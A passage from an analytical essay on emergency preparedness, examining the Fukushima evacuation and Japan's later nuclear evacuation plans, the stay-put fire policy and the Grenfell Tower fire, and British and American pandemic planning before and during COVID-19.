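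Other evidence also counts against the cultural explanation. American regulators approved Alyeska's and BP's plans, and at least one Coast Guard admiral had thought a spill like the Exxon Valdez was impossible. During the Fukushima accident, several Japanese officials disobeyed orders. The town of Miharu gave its residents iodine tablets, which protect the thyroid, and refused the prefecture's order to take them back. Masao Yoshida, the plant's manager, secretly kept pumping seawater into reactor 1 after a TEPCO executive at the prime minister's office told him to stop.

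### Whether too many people left

International House of Japan's *Introduction* (2026) reports that Fukushima Prefecture had counted 2,301 deaths related to the disaster and the evacuation by March 2020. These deaths, from causes such as exhaustion, interrupted medical care and suicide, outnumber the roughly 1,600 that the earthquake and tsunami caused directly in the prefecture. No resident died of radiation sickness. In a sample of about 14,000 residents from three of the more contaminated towns and villages, 0.7% received an external dose of 10 millisieverts or more in the first four months.

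Some critics therefore argue that the evacuation did more harm than the radiation would have done. Suppose that all 160,000 people displaced at the peak had stayed and received an extra 50 millisieverts each. At the usual estimate of a 5% risk of fatal cancer per 1,000 millisieverts, the radiation would eventually have killed about 400 of them. Twice the dose would have killed about 800, still far fewer than 2,301.

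This calculation is too favourable to staying. The count of 2,301 includes people who lost their homes to the tsunami and would have needed shelter anyway. The measured doses were low partly because people had left. More importantly, nobody knew on 12 March how much radiation would escape. Later that month the head of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission gave Kan a worst-case scenario in which people might have to leave areas up to 250 kilometres away, including Tokyo.

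The case against the evacuation is much stronger for particular groups. Frail patients could have stayed indoors for a day or two, with staff and supplies, until someone found proper transport and beds. Many healthy people could probably have gone home sooner. The inquiry described in International House of Japan's *10 year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2022) listed the cost-effectiveness of evacuation among its subjects, which would have been an unlikely topic in 2011.

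### Evacuation plans since the accident

In 2012 the government replaced NISA and the NSC with a more independent Nuclear Regulation Authority. Towns within about 30 kilometres of a reactor now have to plan for an accident. People within 5 kilometres leave before any release if they can, while those farther out stay indoors at first. In its draft replies to public comments, *原子力災害対策指針の改正案についての提出意見及び考え方（案）* (2025), the authority explained that staying indoors reduces exposure and avoids the dangers of evacuation. The authority no longer uses SPEEDI to decide who should leave. Officials instead rely on radiation measurements and aim, within hours, to identify and evacuate areas where these exceed 500 microsieverts an hour.

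Two of these assumptions, usable houses and working monitors, failed on 1 January 2024, when a magnitude 7.6 earthquake hit the Noto peninsula, where the Shika nuclear plant stands. Damage closed 7 of the 11 main roads that the local plan designated for evacuation, and thousands of houses collapsed. Many residents could therefore neither leave nor shelter at home. As many as 18 of about 116 radiation monitors stopped sending data. Shika's reactors had been shut since 2011 and released no significant radiation, so the earthquake tested the plan without a nuclear accident.

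The authority kept its basic approach. Its guidelines tell people within 5 kilometres to shelter if a natural disaster makes evacuation difficult. In FoE Japan's *柏崎刈羽原発からみた改正案の問題点* (2025), a campaigner near the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant complains that by aiming to avoid "or minimize" severe radiation injuries, the authority accepts that some residents will receive higher doses. He also wanted the threshold for rapid evacuation cut from 500 to 200 microsieverts an hour. The authority's approach is reasonable if people have somewhere solid to shelter. In towns like those on Noto, that would mean reinforced public buildings with filters and supplies.

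Unlike its American counterpart, the Nuclear Regulation Authority does not have to assess local evacuation plans before a reactor can run, so opponents have challenged the plans in court. In March 2021 the Mito District Court barred the Tokai No. 2 plant from operating. More than 900,000 people lived within 30 kilometres of the plant, and only 5 of the 14 municipalities in that area had evacuation plans. The plant's owner appealed. In 2023 the Sendai District Court rejected a similar case against the Onagawa plant because the residents had not shown a concrete danger of an accident. That reasoning comes close to restoring the old assumption, since a court that first requires proof that an accident is likely will rarely examine the evacuation plan.

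Onagawa restarted in October 2024 and the Shimane plant two months later. Some of Onagawa's neighbours live farther out on a peninsula and would have to drive towards the reactor to escape, much as residents east of Shoreham would have. The local plan at least accounts for this by having them leave early, along with the people closest to the plant.

In January 2026 TEPCO restarted a reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the first it had restarted since the accident. About 420,000 people live within 30 kilometres of the plant, in one of the snowiest parts of the country. In December 2022 snow trapped hundreds of vehicles on a main road near the plant for more than a day. The national government approved the area's emergency plan in June 2025 and promised to pay for better evacuation roads, but TEPCO started the reactor before the roads were finished.

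## The stay-put policy and the Grenfell Tower fire

Under Japan's guidelines, most people near a damaged reactor should stay indoors at first, because leaving can be more dangerous. British fire services have long given similar advice about fires in blocks of flats. Under the policy known as stay put, the people in the burning flat leave at once and everyone else remains at home unless fire or smoke reaches them. On 14 June 2017 a fire spread over the outside of Grenfell Tower, a 25-storey block in west London, and killed 72 people. The emergency services were still telling residents to stay put while it spread.

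### How stay put works

The stay-put policy depends on compartmentation, which means building each flat with walls, floor, ceiling and a front door that resist fire. Firefighters should then be able to put a fire out before it reaches the neighbours. The London Fire Brigade told residents in *Home fire safety* (2018) that walls, floors and doors would hold back flames and smoke for at least 30 to 60 minutes. The first crews reached Grenfell Tower about five minutes after the first call, so in a sound building they would have had plenty of time.

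A block designed for stay put lacks much of the equipment that a full evacuation would need. If only one household has to leave, a single staircase is enough, and firefighters can climb it without meeting hundreds of people coming down. The block also does not need an alarm that rings in every flat. The Local Government Association's *Fire safety in purpose-built blocks of flats*, the standard guide for English landlords from 2011, advised against such alarms because frequent false alarms would teach residents to ignore them.

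In the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 1 Report* (October 2019), the retired judge Sir Martin Moore-Bick traced the stay-put policy to the first British tower blocks. A 1962 code of practice told designers to stop assuming that everyone must leave a building when a fire breaks out. The 1971 version said that residents "should be safe if they remain where they are", but it also required protected escape routes, since some people would want to leave anyway. Barbara Lane, a fire engineer who gave expert evidence, pointed out that residents who stayed would be safe only if the fire doors, lobbies and staircase worked as intended.

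The stay-put policy had a good record. The Local Government Association counted more than 8,000 fires in purpose-built blocks in England in 2009–10. Firefighters had to help more than five people leave in only 22 of them. Purpose-built flats housed about 10% of the population and had 25% of the fires in homes but 23% of the deaths, so they had slightly fewer deaths per fire than other homes.

These figures provide little evidence about a block with combustible walls, because most of the 8,000 fires never reached the outside of the building. They also count the evacuations that firefighters carried out, which may differ from the number residents needed.

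The guide listed the assumptions behind the policy, including that the building's materials, or the protection around them, made a fire unlikely to spread through its fabric. Some inspectors and risk assessors had treated stay put as unsafe until somebody proved that a block's construction could support it, and some landlords had fitted alarms as a result. The guide called this approach "unduly pessimistic" and advised landlords to question it.

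That advice was defensible for an unaltered concrete block, since opening up walls is expensive and the statistics were reassuring. It was much less suitable for a block that had just been given a new exterior. The guide warned that alterations could damage fire safety, but it gave landlords more encouragement to keep the stay-put policy than to check whether it still applied.

### A new outside wall

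When Grenfell Tower opened in 1974, its outer wall panels were solid concrete, and according to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry, its design fully reflected the principles of compartmentation. Between 2012 and 2016, contractors refurbished the tower and covered it in insulation and metal panels. Each panel on the residential floors contained 3 millimetres of polyethylene, a plastic that melts and burns, between two half-millimetre aluminium sheets. A cavity about 15 centimetres wide and a layer of plastic foam lay behind the panels. The council's building control department inspected the work several times and signed the completion certificate in July 2016.

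The concrete between the flats was as strong as before, but a fire could now leave one flat through the window and enter the others from outside.

### The night of the fire

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:54 a.m. | A resident calls 999 about a fire in his fourth-floor kitchen |
| 12:59 a.m. | The first firefighters arrive |
| About 1:09 a.m. | The fire takes hold in the cladding outside the kitchen |
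| About 1:27 a.m. | Flames reach the top of the tower |
| 1:30 to 1:50 a.m. | The period in which the Inquiry thought commanders should have abandoned stay put |
| About 2:35 a.m. | Control room staff start telling callers to leave |
| 2:47 a.m. | The incident commander abandons stay put |
| 8:07 a.m. | The last survivor leaves the tower |

The fire climbed about one floor a minute and then spread sideways around the building. London Fire Brigade's tallest ladders reached 32 metres, less than half the height of the tower. Operators generally told residents who called 999 from the upper floors that they should stay where they were and that firefighters would come for them.

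The staff giving this advice could not see the fire. Because of maintenance work, they were in a smaller control room that night, which could not receive pictures from the police helicopter. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry heard that some of them found it easier to communicate in the smaller room, so the move was probably not the main problem. The control room staff and the commanders at the tower changed the advice separately, twelve minutes apart.

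Andy Roe abandoned the stay-put policy at 2:47 a.m., only minutes after taking command. He later became head of the Brigade, and in 2024 he said residents had been told to "stay put for too long", according to ASIS International's *Grenfell Tower Fire Inquiry Maps Out Chain of Failures* (2024).

Lane thought the policy had effectively failed by 1:26 a.m. Inside Housing reported that the Inquiry found the commander should have abandoned it by 1:50 a.m., and that doing so would probably have saved "many more lives". The Inquiry made this judgment with hindsight, so it is fair to ask whether an evacuation was practical at that time.

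The staircase was probably wide enough for everyone to evacuate. About 300 people had been in the tower, and at 30 people a minute they could all have passed through the ground-floor exit in ten minutes. The Inquiry stopped investigating the width of the stairs because the width had not played a significant role. Smoke was a greater danger, and it got worse the longer people waited.

Telling everyone to leave would have been difficult. Inside Housing's *Stay put failed almost 90 minutes before Grenfell residents told to leave* describes Lane's view that, without an alarm system, firefighters would have had to rely on loudhailers, 999 calls and knocking on doors. The tower had about 130 flats. The standard first response to a high-rise fire was four fire engines carrying 16 to 20 people, and an ordinary breathing set lasted about half an hour. By 1:31 a.m., however, the commander had asked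 for 25 engines, and control room staff were already on the phone to many of the trapped residents. The case for evacuating by 1:50 is strong, but 1:30 would have been a lot to expect of a commander who had seen the flames reach the roof only three minutes earlier.

### No evacuation plan to switch to

In February 2014 the government advised fire services, in national guidance, to draw up contingency plans and train their staff for evacuating all or part of a high-rise building if compartmentation failed. London Fire Brigade had no such plan for Grenfell Tower. The commander of the first engine to arrive takes charge of a fire by default, and at Grenfell this was a watch manager, a relatively junior officer. Nobody had trained him to recognize a cladding fire or to decide when to evacuate a building.

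Apps, in *Grenfell Tower Inquiry diary week 54*, quotes the finding that stay put had become "an article of faith" within the Brigade, so powerful that departing from it was unthinkable. Evidence to the Inquiry also described evacuation as "something of a blind spot" in the development of the policy. The Inquiry noted that the Brigade was reluctant to believe a building could ever fail to comply with the regulations. This reluctance is close to Clarke's disqualification heuristic. It is also strange in firefighters, who see the results of bad building work more often than most people.

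On 3 July 2009, a fire at Lakanal House, a 14-storey block in south London, killed six people, three of them children. It started on the ninth floor and spread up to the twelfth and down to the fifth. Smoke filled the communal staircase. Several of those who died had stayed in their flats after calling 999.

In 2012 the Brigade published a detailed report on what its control room had done. It found that staff had expected crews to reach callers quickly and had relied on telling callers to stay put. When callers mentioned smoke in the corridor, staff tended to give advice on sheltering without first exploring other ways out. The report suggested that staff keep reassessing each call.

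The report also explained that control room staff had little practice because such calls were rare. Over five years they had taken 728,770 emergency calls, and had stayed on the line to advise someone trapped by fire in only 77 of them. At that rate, if about 96 people shared the work equally, each would take such a call once every six years. The Lakanal House fire produced four such calls, and one officer called the pressure "unique". Grenfell produced far more. Staff took these calls too rarely to learn from experience, so only training could have prepared them for that fire.

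At the inquests in 2013, the coroner made no recommendations about the control room's handling of these calls because the Brigade had already done "extensive work". She had good reason to be impressed, but the work consisted largely of reviews and new policies. According to *London Fire Brigade ‘failed to heed warnings of high-rise fire before Grenfell’* (O'Reilly, 2024), the main finding about the Brigade in the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024) was that Lakanal House had "foreshadowed" Grenfell and that the Brigade had not heeded the warning.

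The coroner also asked the government to review its guidance on fire spreading over outside walls, but the government had not finished the review by June 2017. Nearly Legal's *Grenfell Inquiry Phase 2 report* (2024) attributes much of the government's inaction after Lakanal House to its drive to cut regulation, which ministers enthusiastically supported.

### A sound rule or a fantasy document

The stay-put policy was workable in the kind of building it was designed for, and Grenfell Tower had been such a building for about forty years. Birch argues in *Basic assumptions on fighting fires were rendered invalid at Grenfell* that a series of failures in the building made the advice invalid. On this view, the refurbishment is to blame, and the policy remained sensible for a block with concrete walls.

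It is also unclear whether evacuating every time would be safer. If 50 neighbours took the stairs in each of the 8,000 fires a year, 400,000 people would evacuate annually. The fires at Lakanal House and Grenfell Tower killed 78 people in eight years, about ten a year. Even if routine evacuation had saved all of them, it would have killed as many people as it saved if one evacuee in 40,000 had died from a fall, a heart attack or smoke on the stairs. Nobody knows the true rate.

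The case against stay put is that the people responsible for it had ample warning that its main assumption could fail. ARCH's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 report published* lists cladding fires at tower blocks in Merseyside in 1992 and in Scotland in 1999. In 2001, sixteen years before the Grenfell fire, government tests showed that the type of cladding later used on the tower "burned violently". The government did not tighten the rules and kept the results confidential, so the people who wrote and applied the stay-put advice did not receive them. According to Garden Court Chambers' *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 report* (2024), the Inquiry called the fire the "culmination of decades of failure" by central government and the construction industry.

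The stay-put policy also spared landlords the cost of alarms and second staircases, and let everyone avoid the awkward question of how to get disabled residents out. It may therefore have survived partly for reasons other than its safety record.

Even so, the policy itself was not a fantasy document, because it would have worked at Grenfell with the original walls. The failure was mainly in applying the plan to an emergency it did not suit. The term fits the government's 2014 guidance on evacuation somewhat better, because readers would have thought that fire services had a second plan. But a brigade could have written and practised that plan, which makes it a paper plan in Auf der Heide's sense. Grenfell is also unusual because the firm believers in stay put included the fire commanders who would have to abandon it, whereas Clarke's planners aim to reassure regulators and the public.

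### Residents who could not use the stairs

Fifteen of the 37 disabled residents of Grenfell Tower died, or two in five, compared with about a quarter of everyone in the building. The 2011 guide had said that special provision for disabled people in existing blocks would often be impracticable. A wheelchair user on the fourteenth floor is as safe as anyone else on that floor as long as compartmentation holds, but may have no way out if it fails.

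In 2019 the Inquiry recommended that the law require building owners to prepare a personal emergency evacuation plan for every resident who might be unable to leave unaided. The government consulted on this in 2021 and rejected it in May 2022. It argued that most blocks have no staff at night, that employing some would be very expensive, and that helpers moving slowly down a single staircase could obstruct firefighters and other residents. Disabled residents replied that many of them needed something much cheaper, such as a handrail, a vibrating alarm or a chair that a relative could use on the stairs. They also objected to being left with no alternative to a policy that had already failed twice.

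The government had a point about staffing, but that justified modest plans rather than none. After the 2024 election, the new government reversed the decision. Johnson and Savage (2026), in *Fire Safety (Residential Evacuation Plans) (England) Regulations 2025*, trace the resulting rules to the Inquiry's recommendations.

*The Fire Safety (Residential Evacuation Plans) (England) Regulations 2025* (2025) came into force on 6 April 2026. They cover blocks at least 18 metres or seven storeys high, and blocks over 11 metres where everyone is supposed to leave at once. The owner or manager must make reasonable efforts to find residents who would need help to evacuate, and must offer each one a risk assessment. They then try to agree what the resident should do in a fire, and the owner or manager records the result in writing. With the resident's explicit consent, the owner or manager tells the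 fire service the flat number, the floor and roughly how much help the person needs. London Fire Brigade (2026) set up secure systems to receive this information.

The scheme is weakest on funding and on help with evacuation. An owner must carry out measures that are reasonable and proportionate, but can share the cost among residents only if most of them benefit. Some measures may go ahead only if the disabled resident pays. The regulations do not require anyone to be on duty to carry a person downstairs. For someone who lives alone and cannot use the stairs, the agreed plan may be to wait for firefighters. That is still an improvement on 2017, because the firefighters should know where to find that person.

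### Stay put since Grenfell

Most purpose-built blocks in England still use stay put, but it is no longer automatic. Woking Borough Council's *Fire safety for council homes*, for example, tells tenants that each building has its own strategy, which is "stay put" in some blocks and evacuation in others. Many blocks with dangerous cladding have switched to evacuating everyone at once, using new alarms or staff who patrol day and night, at least until the owners replace the cladding.

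Official guidance was slow to change. The Local Government Association removed the 2011 guide from its website as out of date, according to its page *Fire safety in purpose-built flats*. The Big Red Guide's *Government publishes fire safety guide* reports that the Home Office then put the guide back online while it was being revised, and hired the firm that had drafted the original to do the revision. The firm knew the subject well, but it was being asked to correct its own assumptions.

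Fire commanders now have more options if a stay-put policy fails. London Fire Brigade (2024) reported that by March 2024 it had carried out every recommendation the Inquiry addressed specifically to it in 2019, with new policies, training and equipment. This is the Brigade's own account, and its policies had also improved on paper after the Lakanal House fire. Since December 2022, government guidance has called for new residential blocks over 18 metres to have a system that lets firefighters sound an evacuation signal, and since 30 September 2026, a second staircase.

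The 2025 regulations also make owners of existing blocks write an evacuation plan for the whole building, give it to the fire service and review it every year. They do not require anyone to rehearse it. In an older block without an alarm, a commander who decides to evacuate may still have to send firefighters to knock on every door.

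## Influenza plans and the COVID-19 pandemic

Much like the London Fire Brigade at Grenfell Tower, British pandemic planners had one main plan and no worked-out alternative if its assumptions failed. The plan was for influenza, but in January 2020 a new coronavirus reached Britain. Doctors have since recorded COVID-19, the disease it causes, on more than 220,000 British death certificates.

### What the British strategy assumed

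The Department of Health's *UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy 2011* covered all four nations of the UK. Officials wrote it after the swine flu pandemic of 2009, which turned out to be mild, and warned readers not to expect the next pandemic to be mild too.

The department assumed that nobody could stop a new influenza virus from spreading. Health teams would trace the contacts of the first patients, but once the virus was circulating in the community, they would concentrate on treating the sick. The department thought trying to halt the virus would be "a waste of public health resources". Modelling suggested that cutting air travel to Britain by 90% would delay the peak by only one or two weeks.

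Ordinary life would therefore continue. The government did not plan to close borders, stop mass gatherings or restrict public transport in any pandemic, and it thought crowded events might help morale. People with symptoms would stay at home and report them by telephone or online, and a friend would collect antiviral drugs for them from a national stockpile. These drugs shorten influenza by about half a day to a day if patients take them early, and may prevent some deaths. A vaccine would follow in four to six months, too late for the first wave.

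The department was frank about how many people might die. In its "reasonable worst case", half the population would fall ill and 2.5% of those people would die. In a country of 60 million, that means 750,000 deaths, the figure in the national risk assessments of 2014 and 2016. Because such high rates of both illness and death were unlikely to occur together, the department asked local planners to prepare for 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths, perhaps half of them within three weeks.

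It was less realistic about the economy. Its illustrative estimate of the loss, £28 billion or 1.75% of national income, covered only the effect of people being off work sick. In 2020, when the government closed much of the economy, output fell by about a tenth.

### American plans

American planners also concentrated on influenza, but they were more hopeful about restrictions. Researchers had compared American cities in the 1918 pandemic. Philadelphia held a huge parade after the virus arrived, while St. Louis closed its schools and theatres soon after its first cases. Philadelphia's weekly death rate peaked about eight times higher than St. Louis's.

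In 2007 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) drew on this research in its advice for severe pandemics. To slow the virus until a vaccine was ready, it recommended closing schools for up to 12 weeks, asking patients' families to stay at home, and cancelling large gatherings. A 2017 revision kept similar measures. The British Department of Health accepted that long school closures might slow influenza, but thought they would do too much social harm in all but the worst pandemics.

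The CDC's advice suited COVID-19 better than the British strategy did, but the agency had no power to close schools, and much of the equipment was missing. In early 2020 the national stockpile held about 12 million N95 respirators, the close-fitting masks that protect medical staff. Officials thought a severe pandemic might require 3.5 billion in a year, a rate that would have used up the stockpile in about 30 hours.

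### How the coronavirus broke the assumptions

The British planners expected an incubation period, the time between infection and symptoms, of one to four days. For the original form of COVID-19 it was about five days on average, which gave contact tracers more time. If a patient infects a colleague with influenza on Monday and tracers telephone the colleague on Wednesday, the colleague is probably infectious already. With COVID-19, the colleague would typically become infectious on about Thursday, so the call could prevent further infections. The assumption that nobody could stop the spread was therefore too pessimistic for this virus, at least in a country with plenty of tests and tracers.

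People without symptoms could spread COVID-19, which made it harder to control. An early study of 77 pairs of patients, in which one had infected the other, estimated that 44% of infections happened before the first patient felt ill. The Department of Health had noted that people with few or no symptoms might pass on influenza, but its main method of limiting the spread was to ask sick people to stay at home. By the study's estimate, this would have prevented little more than half of COVID-19 infections even if everyone had stayed at home as soon as they felt ill.

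Patients with severe COVID-19 often needed a ventilator for ten days or more. A hospital that admits five people a day to intensive care needs 25 beds if each stays five days, but 60 if each stays 12. A health service could therefore run out of beds even if it admitted no more patients than it had planned for.

The stockpiled antivirals did not work against the coronavirus. In June 2020 a British trial, which benefited from research protocols prepared in advance, found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among the sickest patients.

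The vaccine also took about twice as long as the influenza planners had allowed, although this was still remarkably fast. Manufacturers make influenza vaccines every year and mostly just have to change the strain, but nobody had ever licensed a coronavirus vaccine for people. Britain began vaccinating the public on 8 December 2020, 11 months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome.

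### Cygnus, Alice and Crimson Contagion

Both countries had rehearsed for a pandemic a few years earlier. In Exercise Cygnus, from 18 to 20 October 2016, more than 950 people from British government departments, health services, local emergency groups and prisons worked through the seventh week of an influenza pandemic. In the scenario, up to half the population was affected, 200,000 to 400,000 people might die, and the vaccine had not arrived. Ministers attended simulated meetings of the government's crisis committee.

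Public Health England's *Annex B* (2020) reports the results. The agency thought the command structure was sound but concluded that Britain's plans and capability were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Some organizations named in the 2011 strategy no longer existed. Some procedures were unwritten and depended on staff who remembered 2009. Hospitals planned to make room by moving patients into social care, but local officials doubted that care providers could cope. In March and April 2020, English hospitals discharged about 25,000 people to care homes, many without a test.

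Sally Davies, then England's chief medical officer, described the exercise at a conference in Doha the following month. "We could not cope with the excess bodies," she said, as New Statesman reported.

Officials had also discussed a coronavirus in Exercise Alice, a table-top exercise in February 2016 about travellers bringing Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) to England. The participants asked for a system to collect data from patients' contacts, a comparison of quarantine with self-monitoring, and a briefing on South Korea's 2015 MERS outbreak. These requests were relevant to 2020, but they concerned an outbreak small enough for existing health teams to trace.

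Between January and August 2019, the US Department of Health and Human Services ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise in which tourists returned from China with a new influenza virus. In the scenario, the first American case was in Chicago, 110 million Americans fell ill, and 586,000 died. Officials from 12 states and many federal agencies took part. They were unsure which federal agency was in charge, states had trouble working out how to request supplies, and American factories could not make enough masks and other equipment. The department finished its report in January 2020, so it had almost no time to correct these problems before the COVID-19 pandemic.

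The British government had more than three years to act on the recommendations from Cygnus before the pandemic. In October 2020 it told Parliament that it had accepted all 22 and acted on each, according to Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 20th October 2020* (2020). The clearest success was a draft bill for an influenza pandemic, which officials quickly turned into the Coronavirus Act. But evidence to the public inquiry showed that by June 2020 officials had completed only eight of the 22. A table released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) shows that they had paused work on the most important one, a single document explaining who would do what, to plan for leaving the European Union without a deal.

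The government refused requests for the Cygnus report before publishing it in October 2020. Peters reported evidence that it had also kept the lessons secret from local government, although councils would have to deal with the bodies and the care homes. The Department of Health and Social Care told an MP in a written answer about Cygnus that learning from such exercises had ensured that the country "remains well prepared" (Parallel Parliament, *Question to the Department of Health and Social Care*).

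### The Inquiry on preparedness

In *Module 1*, her first report as chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, the retired judge Heather Hallett (2024) traced much of the UK's poor preparation to the way the government assessed risks. The government kept only two scenarios for infectious diseases. In the 2019 version, an influenza pandemic killed 820,000 people and any other new disease killed 200. Officials had no scenario between these figures, and COVID-19's death toll fell in that range.

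Planners had based the smaller scenario on SARS, a coronavirus that infected about 8,000 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003 before health workers stopped it. Hallett called this a significant error, because it suggested to the rest of government that only influenza would ever spread widely enough to cause a pandemic. Nobody had rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown.

Between 2008 and 2019, officials also repeatedly claimed in the risk assessments that the health department had a national plan for SARS. The Inquiry asked to see it and received only interim plans from two health agencies. Hallett was not satisfied that a UK-wide plan had ever existed. If it did not, officials had reassured people with a plan that was never written, which goes a step beyond a fantasy document.

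Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's Civil Contingencies Secretariat, told the Inquiry that nobody could reasonably plan for everything and that her office lacked the capacity to work through many pandemic scenarios. Experts throughout the Western world had advised that influenza was the greatest danger, and Hallett thinks it still is, so putting it first was reasonable. But by 2016 SARS and MERS had each killed hundreds of people, and officials had just spent a day discussing MERS. They could have asked what would happen if the next coronavirus spread more easily, which would have cost very little compared with a stockpile of antivirals.

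### The decisions of early 2020

At first the British government largely followed the ideas in the 2011 strategy. On 12 March 2020 it stopped trying to trace every case in the community. The Cheltenham horse racing festival went ahead that week, with attendance of about 250,000 over four days.

On 16 March modellers at Imperial College London published an estimate that COVID-19 might kill 510,000 people in Great Britain if nobody did anything. It might still kill about 250,000 if patients and their households stayed at home and older people avoided contact with others. That day the government advised everyone to avoid unnecessary contact, and a week later it ordered a lockdown. In Hallett's words, the 2011 strategy was "virtually abandoned on its first encounter with the pandemic".

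The estimate of 250,000 COVID-19 deaths was well within the range that the Department of Health had asked local planners to prepare for. Ministers had inherited a plan to manage that many deaths but found that they were unwilling to accept them. Exercise Cygnus could have revealed this, but it started in week seven of its simulated pandemic. Its designers did not ask what could prevent the virus from spreading, and the participants discussed mass burials instead.

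Hallett published her second report, on the governments' decisions, in November 2025. UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) reports her main conclusion that the response was often "too little, too late". She found that the lockdowns undoubtedly saved lives but became inevitable only because of what the four governments did and failed to do. According to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry*, she also criticized "misleading assurances" from the health department and the widespread belief that Britain was well prepared. This is good evidence that the plans did harm, because ministers who thought the department had the matter under control had less reason to hurry in February.

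Her most disputed claim is that a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave, nearly half the total. The Spectator's *Covid report* (2025) objected that modelling cannot establish this. The exact number is certainly doubtful, but acting earlier would very likely have saved many lives. Infections were doubling every three or four days in mid-March, so a week's delay could multiply them by about four.

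Hallett's suggestion that earlier measures might have made a lockdown unnecessary is more speculative. South Korea, which had reformed its disease control after the MERS outbreak, avoided a national lockdown in the first wave, but Britain in February 2020 lacked South Korea's testing capacity.

### The countries ranked first and second

In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The United States came first with 83.5 out of 100, and Britain second with 77.9. The average score was 40.2, and the publishers warned that no country was fully prepared. On 26 February 2020 President Trump held up a chart of the rankings at a press conference and said that the United States was "rated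 number one".

Researchers used public information to answer 140 questions about each country, such as whether it had a national plan for health emergencies and whether it had held exercises. A government could earn points for having a plan even if no one had shown that the plan would work.

Abbey and colleagues found that wealthy countries' scores on the index did not predict their results in the first months of the pandemic. Some early comparisons of all countries even found more reported deaths in the countries with higher scores.

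Such comparisons can mislead for two reasons. COVID-19 was far more dangerous to old people, and countries with high scores tend to have older populations. They also test more people and keep better records of deaths. For example, a country might have a population so young that its infections would have killed only 500 people per million with average care, but lose 1,500. If it reports only 200 of those deaths, it will seem to have done ten times better than a country that reports all of its 2,000 deaths per million.

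Jorge Ledesma and colleagues tried to correct both problems in a 2023 study in BMJ Global Health. They used estimates of excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in normal years) and compared each country's total with what its age structure would predict. After they also allowed for income, countries with higher scores had lower mortality. This is better evidence than a comparison of reported deaths, but it isn't conclusive, because the result did not hold when they used excess death estimates from the World Health Organization (WHO) or The Economist, and some of the researchers had worked on the index.

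Even after adjustment for age, the index does not always track how countries fared. A 2022 Lancet study of 177 countries adjusted for age and other factors and found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. It did find fewer infections in countries where people trusted one another and their government. The index probably captures useful differences between countries with laboratories and those without, but it could not show whether the United States was better prepared than South Korea, which it ranked ninth.

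### Symbolic plans, the wrong disease or bad leadership

Clarke's theory fits the British assurances better than the British strategy. The Department of Health wrote openly about mass deaths and overwhelmed intensive care units, which was unlikely to reassure anyone. It also bought antivirals and antibiotics and kept stocks of protective equipment. But officials kept the Cygnus findings secret, referred to a SARS plan that nobody could produce, and told Parliament that the country was well prepared. In doing so, they used the existence of plans to persuade people that the danger was under control.

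When Cygnus tested Britain's pandemic strategy against influenza, the disease it was written for, Public Health England found the country's preparations insufficient. An influenza pandemic that killed 300,000 people would probably also have led ministers to ask why nobody was trying to stop it. Many people have nevertheless argued that Britain had a sound plan for the wrong disease. The difference between the diseases does explain the useless antivirals and the neglect of testing. The stockpile of protective equipment also had no gowns, although government advisers had recommended adding them in June 2019.

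The argument that leaders ignored good plans is stronger in the United States. In 2016 President Obama's National Security Council staff wrote a 69-page playbook for outbreaks of new diseases, including coronaviruses, with questions for the White House to ask at each stage. Politico reported in March 2020 that the Trump administration had not followed it, and officials replied that they had newer plans. Trump also played down the danger for weeks. But he was not responsible for previous administrations' failure to replace the masks used in 2009, or for the faulty test kits that the CDC sent out in February, which left the country with little idea of where the virus was.

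In Britain, more people would have died if leaders had followed the influenza plan for longer. They deserve criticism for abandoning it late and for having nothing to replace it with.

### Pandemic planning since 2020

In her first report, Hallett recommended a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years and an independent statutory body to oversee preparedness (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2024). The government held Exercise Pegasus in autumn 2025. Every government department, the devolved governments and local emergency groups responded to a simulated pathogen over several weeks. Before the exercise, Ball noted in *Lessons from Covid* that its findings were meant to be made public, unlike those of Cygnus.

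The health department has since replaced the 2011 document with a strategy for pandemics in general. HEFMA's *Future pandemic preparedness stepped up in new strategy* reports that the strategy was informed by early findings from Pegasus and is backed by about £1 billion of investment. The department promises to keep replenishing stocks of protective equipment in a variety of sizes and to review each department's response plan. A general strategy avoids the worst mistake of the old one, but the government will still have to decide which tests, drugs and equipment to buy, which depends on the disease.

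The United States has been less consistent. Congress created a White House office for pandemic preparedness in 2022, but by mid-2025 it had hardly any staff. That August, the health department cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. These vaccines are among the fastest to adapt to a new virus and were central to the American response in 2020.

Amendments to the International Health Regulations came into force in September 2025. They let the head of the WHO declare a "pandemic emergency", a new, higher level of alert, but each government still decides how to respond. The WHO's members had also adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025. Manufacturers that join its supply system would make 20% of their pandemic vaccines, drugs and tests available to the WHO for distribution, at least half of that as a donation. In return, they would get access to samples and genetic data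 from new viruses.

The members left the rules for this exchange to an annex, which they aimed to finish in time for their May 2026 assembly. Governments cannot sign the agreement until the assembly adopts the annex, and 60 of them must then ratify it before it takes effect. The United States, home to several of the largest vaccine manufacturers, rejected the amended regulations and left the WHO in January 2026.

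## Emergency preparations that worked

Some preparations worked in the pandemic that overwhelmed the British influenza strategy. South Korea was soon testing thousands of people a day, and British researchers began collecting data from patients under a protocol that an ethics committee had approved years before. Other preparations worked in a cyclone, a reactor accident, an aircraft fire and a tsunami. People also improvised in these emergencies and were often lucky, so it is hard to judge how much the preparations contributed.

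### South Korea after MERS

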